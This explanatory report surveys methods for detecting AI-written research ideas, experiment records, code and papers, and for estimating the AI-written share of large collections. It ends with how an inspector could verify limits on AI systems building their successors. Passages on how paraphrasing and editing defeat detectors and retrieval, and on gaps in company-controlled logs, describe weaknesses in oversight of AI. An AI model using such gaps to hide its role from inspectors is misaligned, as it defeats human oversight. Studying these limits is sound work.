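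The two sources also differed in ways that have little to do with who had the idea. The human ideas came from the openings of finished, accepted papers, while the model's ideas were untested proposals. In one example from the study, the human idea's summary names a completed dataset, while the model's includes plans to consult experts. A classifier could learn to separate finished work from plans. Another telltale word was "transformer", a neural network design introduced in 2017. Models from 2024 may have proposed transformers for problems that researchers had tackled before the design was common, in which case the word partly indicates when the idea was written.

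A classifier that recognised the ideas themselves should have kept most of its accuracy when models restated them faithfully. Restatement cut BigBird's lead over guessing by more than two-thirds, from 42 points to 13. The remaining 13 points could come from the ideas or from leftover vocabulary, and the study can't separate the two. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that existing classifiers depend heavily on surface features.

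Restating an idea briefly can also remove part of it, which may explain some of the loss. In the same example, the accounts for non-experts describe two large collections of real programming tasks, with few details to tell them apart. A cleaner test would have people write out both kinds of idea in their own words, at equal length and with equal detail.

### Repetition among generated ideas

A single idea may contain too little evidence for detection, but many ideas from the same model might show a pattern. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short ideas on each of several language-processing topics. They used an encoder to compare the ideas and counted one as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8 (identical texts score 1). Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates.

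In the same study, expert reviewers gave the best AI-generated ideas an average novelty score of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for ideas by other experts. An idea can therefore look original on its own and still be one of many near-copies. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, notes that scoring the novelty of ideas one at a time cannot detect this loss of variety.

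The figure of 200 isn't a fixed property of language models. A new idea is more likely to match an earlier one as the number of earlier ideas grows, and nobody asked people for 4,000 ideas on one topic to see how often they would repeat themselves. The generation method also affects the number of unique ideas. *Nova* (2024) produced 3.4 times as many by having the model plan new literature searches between rounds.

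Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, studied how giving models papers to read affects the variety of their ideas, using 45,000 machine learning ideas from ten open-weight models. Ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without any papers. When the researchers pooled ideas generated from different sets of papers, four of the five ways of choosing papers gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than using none. Someone who gives a model different papers each time will therefore get a less repetitive batch of ideas, even if they aren't trying to avoid detection.

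The researchers also removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the same idea changed. For a given part of the proposal, such as its motivation, 39% to 43% of pairs of ideas depended most on the same paper, compared with 12.5% if each of the eight papers were equally likely. The order in which the model received the papers also strongly affected the result. This method is useful for studying a model, but an outside investigator could rarely use it because it requires the model's weights and the exact papers it read.

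### One idea and a batch of fifty

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared 11,683 ideas from published papers with ideas that nine models generated from the titles and abstracts of earlier work related to each one. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas, and between 22.5% and 38.7% relied mainly on combining existing methods, compared with 5.1%. Changing the prompt had little effect on this tendency, and extra reasoning strengthened it in both models tested with it.

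If an investigator treated every "connecting" idea as AI-generated, they would correctly flag 47.1% of the ideas from the model that produces such ideas least often, and wrongly flag 12.1% of human ideas. If 6% of all ideas were AI-generated, precision would be about 20% for that model and only about 25% for the model that produces "connecting" ideas most often.

A batch of ideas could provide much stronger evidence. Among 50 ideas, about 6 would be of this kind if they all came from people, and about 24 if they all came from the model with the lowest rate. An investigator who flagged every batch with at least 15 would have a false positive rate of about 0.06% and a true positive rate above 99%, according to the binomial formula.

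That calculation assumes that the ideas in a batch are independent and that the human average applies to the people under suspicion. Neither is likely for a single research group. The 12.1% is an average over thousands of papers, and a group that specialises in combining methods could reach 15 in every batch without using a model. The investigator would need a large set of the group's own ideas from before the tools existed for comparison. Researchers who use models also choose which suggestions to keep, and their choices may remove the pattern. Even a convincing result for the batch wouldn't show which of its ideas came from a model.

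The human reference also has weaknesses. A model rewrote the human ideas as proposals, and models may have suggested some of the ideas themselves, since the papers date from 2023 to 2026. If they did, the true gap is probably larger.

Different models also tend to produce similar ideas. When two models worked from the same earlier papers, their ideas had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 between each model's ideas and the human ones. *IDEAFix* (2026) found similar convergence between companies' models on general innovation tasks. An investigator could therefore ask several models for ideas on the same problem and compare them with the suspect idea, though neither study measured how well that would work. The differences in similarity are small, and a close match may only mean that the idea was obvious enough for a person to have it too.

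### Ideas that resemble earlier papers

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 model-written research documents. The experts found that 12 (24%) copied all or much of a method from earlier work, and the researchers who had developed those methods agreed. The share was 36% when cases in which the original researchers couldn't be reached were included. The automated checks in the systems that generated the documents had missed the copying.

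An expert can trace an idea to its source, which a classifier can't do. But people also copy ideas or arrive at them independently, and the experts did not search for the sources of human proposals in the same way. Without that comparison, a close match is only weak evidence that a model produced the idea, even though it is good evidence of borrowing.

### Plans for a study

A study design contains many decisions, so it might provide more evidence of authorship than a short idea. The best comparison comes from social science. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each run 20 independent analyses of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They compared these with analyses by 20 human teams, drawn from 73 that had studied the same question with the same data.

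Codex's choices of method varied about as much as the human teams' did, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many statistical models per analysis as Codex. But some checks appeared only in the agents' plans. Every agent plan proposed comparing alternative sources of immigration data, and 90% of Claude Code's plans proposed repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time. No human plan mentioned either. This difference may partly reflect how the groups recorded their plans. The agents wrote full design documents, while the human plans came from shorter descriptions, and the human teams ran more models than they had planned.

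Codex repeated models somewhat less often than the human teams did, but in larger clusters. About a third of the human teams' models had an exact duplicate within the group, compared with 26% of Codex's. The largest cluster of identical models contained three for the human teams and 17 for Codex, although the two groups ran similar numbers of models. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the agents' clusters mostly to repeated checks on one preferred design. Detecting this pattern also requires a collection of work, and the evidence comes from a single question outside machine learning.

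### What an experiment leaves behind

Records that a machine learning experiment produces but the paper leaves out can help show who made the decisions. Configuration files store settings such as the learning rate, logs give the time and result of each run, and old code branches may preserve approaches that failed.

One configuration file is unlikely to reveal much, since a learning rate of 0.001 is the same whoever chose it. A series of files shows how someone searched for better settings, but a regular pattern isn't evidence of a language model, because researchers have long used ordinary software to automate this search. Agents can also rewrite the data processing, the model and the test procedure between runs, so changes to the code are probably more informative than changes to the numbers. This is an inference from how the tools work, as no study seems to have measured it.

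The timing of runs depends heavily on the agent. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus read new results and revised its experiments throughout a 12-hour budget. Codex spent about an hour preparing one long script, which then ran more than a hundred experiments while Codex waited. Gemini alternated between the two approaches. A researcher who starts a large search before going home would leave timestamps much like Codex's. One person would find it harder to make hundreds of revisions over 12 hours without a break, each soon after the latest result, though a team working in shifts might manage it.

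Some agent systems keep records that make such inferences unnecessary. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) logs each attempt with its score, running time and a status of "keep", "discard" or "crash", and stores selected code changes with the final report. *RSI-Master* (2026) links each experiment to the saved models it builds on. Like a commit trailer, a log in one of these formats is good evidence that the system took part, but a missing log is only weak evidence that it did not.

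### Agents and people on the same competitions

No study appears to have built a detector that separates agent-run from human-run machine learning experiments and measured its error rates. The nearest comparison is *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which examined 430 human histories and 207 agent histories from seven competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. The agent histories came from two systems, Codex and MLEvolve, both running GPT-5.4-mini. MLEvolve develops several solutions in parallel, so the 207 histories include many overlapping branches of the same 13 searches.

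| | People | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed direction | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Versions that returned to an abandoned approach | 9.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Histories with at least one such return | 32.8% | 14.3% | 0% |

The last two rows compare the agents with the most successful people. A change of direction here means a new type of model, data representation, training objective or test procedure. One agent changes direction more often than the people do and the other less often, so a rule designed to catch one would miss the other.

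The absence of any return to an abandoned approach barely changes the odds that a single project was an agent's work. Agents almost never made such a return, but two-thirds of the human histories didn't contain one either. A history without a return is only about 1.3 times as likely from Codex as from a human, and 1.5 times as likely from MLEvolve.

Individual runs also varied. The ten Codex runs in the main comparison contained between 3 and 1,017 edits, and the share of edits that changed direction ranged from zero to 62.5%, with the extremes all in very short runs. An ordinary planning prompt, meant to improve results, cut one of Codex's most distinctive behaviors, adjusting the weights of models it had already combined, to about a fifth of its previous level. The prompt also raised the share of small early edits from almost zero to above that of the best people.

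A classifier trained on these histories could tell humans from agents by timestamps alone, because the human histories had to span at least three days, while the agents had 12 hours. It could also use the presence of a score, since nearly every agent version had one, compared with 45% of human versions. Yan and colleagues checked that their main findings held when they compared only scored versions. That check supports the differences in behavior, but it doesn't show how accurate a detector would be on unfamiliar projects.

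Codex keeps no history of its branches, so the researchers could study its abandoned work only because they had saved each version in a separate Git record. When research groups publish only a final script and a table of results, outsiders cannot examine the sequence of decisions behind them.

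## Estimating the AI-written share of a body of work

A detector that is too unreliable to judge one file may still give a useful estimate of the AI-written share of a thousand files. An investigator can estimate that share from the overall flag rate if she knows how often the detector flags AI-written and human-written files, even if she cannot tell which individual flags are mistakes. Random variation affects the estimate less as the collection grows.

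### From flagged files to a share

Let s be the AI-written share of a collection and d the fraction of its files that the detector flags. The detector flags a fraction T of the AI-written files and a fraction F of the human ones, so

d = sT + (1 − s)F

Solving for s gives

s = (d − F) / (T − F)

Suppose the invented detector, with T = 50% and F = 6%, flags 30% of 1,000 files. The estimated AI-written share is 24/44, or about 55%. Random variation in the number of flags gives this estimate a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 48% and 61%. The estimate is fairly precise even though the detector misses half of all AI-written files. However, the detector can't identify the 270 or so AI-written files among the 700 it didn't flag.

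The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the investigator knows T. If the files came from a new model and the detector catches only 30% of that model's work, the same data imply a share of 24/24, or 100%. A drop of that size is realistic, since Nakajima and Mizuno's prose detectors caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites before retraining. Checking more files would reduce the random error but not the error from a wrong T. If T were below 30%, the formula would give a share above 100%, which would reveal the problem. If T were 40%, the formula would give a share of 71%, and the investigator could not tell from the data that 55% was wrong.

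Someone who knows F but not T can still calculate a minimum share. T can't exceed 100%, so the share in this example is at least 24/94, or about 26%.

When AI-written work is rare, F matters more than T. In the original example, the detector flagged 8.6% of 10,000 files, and the formula recovers the 6% that were AI-written. If F were 4%, the same number of flags would imply a share of 10%, and if F were 8%, it would imply only 1.5%.

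T also depends on how people use the model. At a 1% false positive rate, the token ratio in *From Tokens to Files* detected about 79% of files that a model wrote from a specification but under 6% of human files in which a model filled gaps. If models wrote 20% of the files in a codebase and filled gaps in another 40%, an investigator who used 79% for T would estimate the AI-written share at about 22%. This is close to the share of files written entirely by models, but it leaves out nearly all the files of mixed authorship.

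### AI-written functions on GitHub

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) report the largest study to use this correction on code. They collected more than 30 million commits to open-source Python projects, made between 2019 and 2024 by 100,097 developers in the United States and 60,000 in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. From these they extracted 5 million functions, blocks of code that each perform one task. According to the study's 2025 preprint, they kept a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines. The results therefore cover only new or largely rewritten functions.

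The classifier used GraphCodeBERT, an encoder that takes as input the flow of data between variables as well as the code's text. Its human-written examples were mostly functions from 2018, with some later ones from programming benchmarks. For the AI-written examples, one language model described each human-written function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. On held-out functions, the classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and an average true positive rate of 0.95.

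After correction, models had written about 29% of the US functions by the end of 2024. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* gives estimates for the same date of 24% for France, 23% for Germany, 20% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China, and puts the US share at around 5% in 2022. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%.

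The rise in the AI-written share is more certain than its level, because a constant error in F would affect every year and couldn't produce an increase by itself. Daniotti and colleagues also found that the US share rose sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and the next generation of models. Gradual changes in how people write code wouldn't cause sharp rises at those times.

The level depends on whether the test rates hold for real projects. The classifier was somewhat less accurate on newer models and on code from real conversations with chatbots, which suggests that T was below 95% in practice and the true share above 29%. Suppose F was 10%. A share of 29% would mean that the classifier flagged about 35% of functions. If T was 75%, the same flag rate would imply a share of 38%. If F had instead risen to 15% because people now write more like models, the share would be about 25%.

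Daniotti and colleagues point out that 29% is close to the shares of AI-written code claimed at Microsoft and Amazon, but this is weak support because companies may count such code differently. A comparison with attribution labels is more informative. Hora and Robbes found agents' names on only about 4% of commits in 2025, even in repositories set up for agents. The 29% and 4% figures measure different things, but a classifier can also count AI-written code that has no label.

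The method works much less well for individuals. The preprint estimated each developer's use of AI from eight functions at a time. Even with T at 95% and F at 10%, such an estimate would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The preprint found stronger links between AI use and output when it averaged over more functions, which it attributes to smaller measurement errors.

### Mixtures of word frequencies

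For papers and reviews, researchers can estimate a share without classifying any document. In the earlier example, "findings" appears in 2% of human sentences and 6% of AI-written ones, so the word works like a very weak detector with F = 2% and T = 6%. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a conference's papers, the estimated AI-written share of those sentences is (3 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 25%.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, combined many words in this way to study peer reviews at AI conferences. They gave a language model the conferences' instructions for reviewers and had it write reviews. From these and from human reviews, they estimated how likely each source was to use each word. If P(x) is the probability of text x under the human word frequencies and Q(x) its probability under the model's, the estimated share is the α that maximises

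Σ log [(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

where the sum runs over all the texts. Before using the method on real reviews, they checked it on collections they had mixed themselves, where they knew the correct share.

Q is the weak point. If the models people actually use put "findings" in 10% of their sentences, the share in the example above is 12.5%, half the first estimate. Real studies have differed by about as much. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) compare two mixture estimates for abstracts of computer science preprints from early 2024, one of 18% by Liang's group and another of 35%. They attribute the difference to the prompts and models each team used to generate its examples.

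An error in P can make human writing look AI-written. If researchers in one field used "findings" in 3% of their sentences before language models existed, the 2% benchmark would lead to an estimate that 25% of their work was AI-written, even if they wrote all of it themselves. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) addresses this by comparing a benchmark pooled over all countries and fields with a separate benchmark for each group. It also runs the method on publications from 2021, where any substantial estimate would have to be an error. A conference could run the same check on its own past papers.

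### Excess vocabulary

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that needs no generated examples and resembles the calculation of excess deaths in a pandemic. The researchers predicted how often each word would have appeared in biomedical abstracts if earlier trends had continued. Among words that could occur in any paper, they found 379 that had become much more common than predicted, including "delves", "potential" and "these". The gap between observed and predicted frequency implies that AI was used in at least 14% of abstracts in 2024.

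Holzwarth and colleagues improved on this minimum. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in their collection contained "these", compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend, a simple gap of 17 percentage points. In the share formula, 50% is the flagged fraction and 33% is F. T is unknown but can't exceed 100%, so the share is at least 17/67, or 25%.

The researchers then looked for any word from a large set instead of a single word. As the set grows, T, the share of model-edited texts that contain at least one of the words, approaches 100%, and the minimum approaches the true share. They discarded sets with large standard errors and used the highest minimum among the rest as their estimate.

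They applied this to 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. The table compares their estimates with earlier ones.

| Method | Texts | Period | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, Liang's group | Computer science abstracts | February 2024 | 18% |
| Mixture, Liang's group | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 23% |
| Frequency gap | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 14% |
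| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2024 | 52% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% |

The 89% is the share of papers in which a model wrote or edited any text, even if it only polished one paragraph. When the researchers took a random 255-word passage from each paper, the estimate for December 2025 fell to 40%. It was 68% for passages from discussion sections and 32% for those from methods sections. None of these figures is the share of words that came from a model.

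With a large word set, the estimate is sensitive to the assumed human rate, because many human texts also contain at least one of the words. For a comparison between countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of 251 words. At least one of them appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. If human writing had stayed at 83%, the share of papers with AI help in 2025 would be 12/17, or about 71%. Their own estimate, which allows for the earlier trend, is 68%. But if people had picked up some of these words and reached 90% without using a model, the share would be only 50%.

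Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. The simulation kept human word use constant, so the test supports the arithmetic but not the assumption about how people write now. They acknowledge that people may copy words that models use often or deliberately avoid them, and they expect both effects to be smaller than that of direct AI editing. They also cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used language models for writing assistance. The survey makes a high share plausible but can't confirm the 89% estimate.

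A single research group would also have too few papers for this method. With 100 papers and the 251-word set, random variation alone would give a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

### A limit on judging one text

The total variation distance between human and AI-written texts, TV, is also the largest value of T − F that any detector could achieve. At any threshold, T is therefore at most F + TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to derive a limit on AUC:

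AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI-written and human-written texts is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false positive rate, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI-written texts. A small TV also makes share estimates less reliable. If the true positive rate (T) exceeds the false positive rate (F) by 0.2, an error of 2 percentage points in the same direction in both T and F shifts the estimated share by 10 points.

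Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will probably shrink as models get better at imitating people. They offer some evidence for this but acknowledge that TV is hard to estimate for real text. Measured error rates can still give a lower bound. The token ratio's 79% TPR at a 1% FPR implies a TV of at least about 0.78 between the human files and those that recent models wrote from a specification. For files in which models only filled gaps, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 0.05. The detector may be weak, or these files may differ little from the human ones.

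### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that an investigator often has more than one text. Their example is a Twitter account run by either a bot or a person. If the posts are independent, the TV distance between the two possible sources approaches 1 exponentially as the number of posts grows, however small it is for a single post. The number of posts needed for a given AUC is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so halving TV requires about four times as many posts. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, likewise describes the limit as too pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the texts.

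A detector that flags 60% of an agent's commits and 40% of human ones (T − F = 0.2) is nearly useless for judging a single commit. But suppose an investigator has 100 independent commits, all from the same source, and attributes them to an agent if the detector flags at least 51. She will correctly identify an agent about 97% of the time and wrongly accuse a person less than 2% of the time.

Commits from one team rarely meet either condition. People and agents often work on the same project, so its commits come from several sources. If an agent made 30 of the 100 commits, the detector would flag about 46, and the investigator would usually conclude that people had made them all. The share formula suits this case better, since (46 − 40)/20 gives the correct 30%. But its standard error would be about 24 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 would take around 2,400 independent commits.

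The commits aren't independent either. Teammates follow the same conventions, use the same templates and return to the same files. Suppose the correlation between the detector's verdicts on any two of the team's commits is just 0.1. The 100 commits then contain as much information as about nine independent ones:

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9.2

With the same cut-off of 51 flags, the investigator would now wrongly accuse about a quarter of human teams and miss more than a quarter of the agents. Collecting more commits from the same team would hardly help, because at this correlation even a million provide no more information than ten independent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a result for dependent samples, but an investigator would still have to find out how strong the dependence is in the team's work.

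Some of this correlation comes from stable habits. An investigator can allow for these by measuring F on the team's own older commits. T is harder to measure for one team. Commits labelled as an agent's can provide examples, but the agent's unlabelled work may look different, especially if someone rewrote the commit message. For an estimate across an organisation, a few commits from each of many teams would be more informative than thousands from one.

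## Using the evidence inside an AI developer

Suppose a rule limits how far AI systems may develop their own successors, and an inspector enforces it by examining a company's training code, experiment records and paper drafts. She has far better access than a maintainer or conference organiser. But models have already written most of the code she examines, outsiders have never used some of those models, and the company itself keeps the records.

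### What current proposals would check

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Each developer would have to confirm that the others had stopped, and Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The post leaves open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge disputes.

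Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, has a more concrete plan. Independent evaluators from several organisations would work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as how much AI research is done by AI.

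OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes comparing developers by how well their models predict text held out of training. On OpenAI's main test set, log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. A limit based on this measure would restrict progress regardless of who did the work, so an inspector wouldn't need to know who wrote anything. But an inspector couldn't use the measure to enforce a limit on how much of the work AI does, because a team of people and a team of agents could reach the same score.

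Evidence of authorship matters for rules about who does the work. One rule might require people to write certain code. Another might let models write all the code but require people to decide which experiments to run.

### When most of the code is AI-written

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Suppose AI wrote 800 of 1,000 files at an inspected company, and the inspector uses the hypothetical detector from earlier, with T = 50% and F = 6%.

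| Detector's verdict | AI-written files | Human-written files | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 400 | 12 | 97% |
| Human | 400 | 188 | 32% |

When 6% of files were AI-written, only 35% of the same detector's "AI" verdicts were right. Here 97% are right, but that is less impressive than it looks, because labelling every file AI-written would be right 80% of the time. A "human" verdict raises the chance of human authorship only from 20% to 32%, which is too low to certify that a person wrote the file.

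The share of "human" verdicts that are right is

(1 − b)(1 − F) / ((1 − b)(1 − F) + b(1 − T))

Reducing false positives hardly helps, because even with F = 0, only a third of the "human" verdicts would be right. Their reliability depends mainly on T, which would have to reach about 77% for half of them to be right and 98.8% for 95% of them. Lowering the threshold would raise T, but if F rose to 60% as a result, T would have to reach about 99.5% for 95% of the "human" verdicts to be right, and most human authors would not get their certificate.

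Real detectors fall well short of this. At an FPR of 1%, the token ratio in *From Tokens to Files* caught about 79% of files that models wrote from a specification. If all 800 AI-written files were of that kind, 55% of its "human" verdicts would be right. If all 800 were human files in which a model had filled gaps, 21% would be right, barely better than the 20% she could assume without a detector.

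Code that a rule reserves for people may have a different base rate. If the inspector thinks that 10% of those files are AI-written, a file that passes the invented detector is 94% likely to be human-written, up from 90% before the test. About half of the files it flags would also be human-written. The company might insist that the base rate is 1%, and a critic might say 50%, and the detector's results on single files can't show who is right. If the rule instead capped the overall share of AI-written code, she could use the corrected flag rate and wouldn't have to judge individual files.

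### Who typed the code and who directed the work

Four months after the period covered by the 80% figure, Anthropic published a new index that measures something different. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

| | Over 80% | 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Month measured | May 2026 | August 2026 |
| What Anthropic counted | Lines of code merged into production | AI research and development work |
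| What qualified | Lines it could attribute to Claude | Work in which Claude did most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision |
| Evidence | The company's attribution software | Slack messages and other internal records |

The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", which can mean doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads". More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

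The 80% figure also depends on what the company counts. Fortune (2026) reported that in January an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, while Boris Cherny, one of its engineers, said AI wrote all of his code. Anthropic's leaders have since estimated 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. An inspector would care a great deal about experimental code, but the more careful measurement leaves out code that never reaches production.

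Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how much code Claude typed under close human direction, because the units differ. In one example from Anthropic, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to a single debugging flag in about two hours. A fix like that may add almost nothing to a line count, even though Claude chose most of the steps. Claude could also add 2,000 lines to the count without leading any of the work, if a researcher specified every detail of the experiment.

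Directing research also involves decisions at several levels. In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and the scoring criteria. That project would break a rule that people must decide which experiments to run, but it would comply with a rule that people must choose the research goals. Proving who wrote the code therefore wouldn't settle whether there was a breach. Proof that a person typed the code wouldn't clear the company either, since the person may have been carrying out a model's plan.

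A rule meant to slow AI development could fail even if people directed all the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this figure is very uncertain and doesn't measure the share of code that AI wrote. It also heard that researchers used the models mostly as assistants. METR's evidence included benchmark scores, data on computing power and interviews with staff, which can help show how much AI speeds up research in a way that even a perfect authorship detector could not.

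### Why a company's own code is hard to test

Much of the code may come from models whose output no outside detector has been trained on. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and that these were behind the productivity gains it described. Since a detector's thresholds and vocabulary often transfer badly to unseen agents, an inspector would want samples from every internal model to retrain hers. She would depend on the company to list all the models, and she might have to collect new samples and retrain every month or two.

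A recent sample of purely human code would be even harder to get. One Anthropic employee told colleagues that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Code from before February 2025 is mostly human-written, because Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was then in the low single digits, although staff were already pasting in snippets from chatbots. As with any old control sample, this code may not match what people write by hand now, and employees hired later have no code at the company from that period.

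The inspector could ask staff to write new files by hand while someone watched. If her detector flagged none of 300 such files, its false positive rate would probably be below 1%. The files would at least be current code, though people who are out of practice and being watched may not write as they normally would.

Internal templates, shared libraries and automatic formatting add to the problem, as boilerplate does in any training script. Anthropic notes that the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code and other material that nobody wrote by hand, so the human-written share must be smaller than the share not attributed to Claude. An inspector who used all the unattributed lines as her human sample would train the detector partly on code that no human wrote.

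The company also controls the labels. Anthropic admits that its attribution software has gaps, which would make its published share of AI-written code too low. A company that sells a coding agent currently has a commercial reason to report that the agent writes most of its code, but a rule limiting AI's role would give it a reason to report a low share. Accurate labels today are therefore weak evidence that labels would stay accurate under such a rule.

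Outside reviewers have already found problems with a developer's account of its own automation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey's sample was too small and its questions were too coarse. METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

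An inspector who sees all the evidence may still be unable to share it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. His concern is reasonable and would apply to almost any inspection of this kind. A rival asked to slow down in return would have to trust the inspector's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

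### Matching code to stored outputs

An inspector with access to a model's past outputs can search them for the suspect code and rely less on guesses based on style. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), by Krishna and colleagues, proposed this method for prose. The operator stores everything its model writes. To check a text, a program searches the store for the most similar output and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Because the program can compare meaning as well as exact wording, some paraphrased text still matches.

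*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* points out that only someone with the store of model outputs can search it. The operator controls access to the store much as it controls a watermark key, but a rule could require it to give the inspector access. Retrieval also works on unreleased models without retraining, if the store includes their outputs.

Editing makes a text harder to match to its original. The same survey reports that five successive rounds of paraphrasing can cut the accuracy of retrieval by 75%. It's unclear how many of those texts kept their original meaning, and where the meaning changed, failing to match them was arguably correct. Tests can partly check whether edited code still does the same thing, but two people can independently write programs that pass the same tests, so identical behaviour doesn't prove a common origin.

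Code written by agents may be easier to trace than code from chatbots. A student copies a chatbot's answer and edits it somewhere else, whereas an agent writes directly into the project's files. The agent's log can contain the exact change, and Git can show how people edited the code afterwards. The inspector could then follow a function from the agent's first version to the current one, even if little of the original wording survived. The link between the model's output and the final code is much weaker when someone reads a model's answer and types their own version.

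Large stores produce accidental matches. At Anthropic, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further review, according to Mint, and Business Today gives the rate as one or two per 1,000. Together these figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or a billion in 10 to 20 weeks. If an unrelated transcript has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a given human-written file, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false match in a billion is

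1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 63%

If the inspector searched only 10,000 transcripts, all from the same project and the week before the commit, the probability would be about one in 100,000. Boilerplate would cause far more matches than this simple calculation suggests, so she should give more weight to long, distinctive passages.

She also has to check whether the code appeared first in the model's output or in a person's work. Agents read existing code and often repeat parts of it in their output, so the store will contain a lot of code that people wrote. A match is evidence of AI authorship only if the model's output is older than the first human version.

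The prompts stored with the outputs may be more valuable than the match itself. They can show whether a researcher specified an experiment or asked the model to propose one, which is the evidence needed to apply a rule about human direction. But a detailed prompt looks like human direction even if its author got the plan from another model, or from a conversation that the store doesn't cover.

### Complete logs and outside custody

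A close match with an earlier output is good evidence that a model wrote the code, even if the store is missing many outputs, but a failed search is evidence of human authorship only if the store is nearly complete. Let c be the share of AI-written files whose original outputs are in the store, and m the share of those that the matcher finds. The true positive rate is T = cm. The table assumes that 80% of files are AI-written and that the search falsely matches 0.1% of human-written files.

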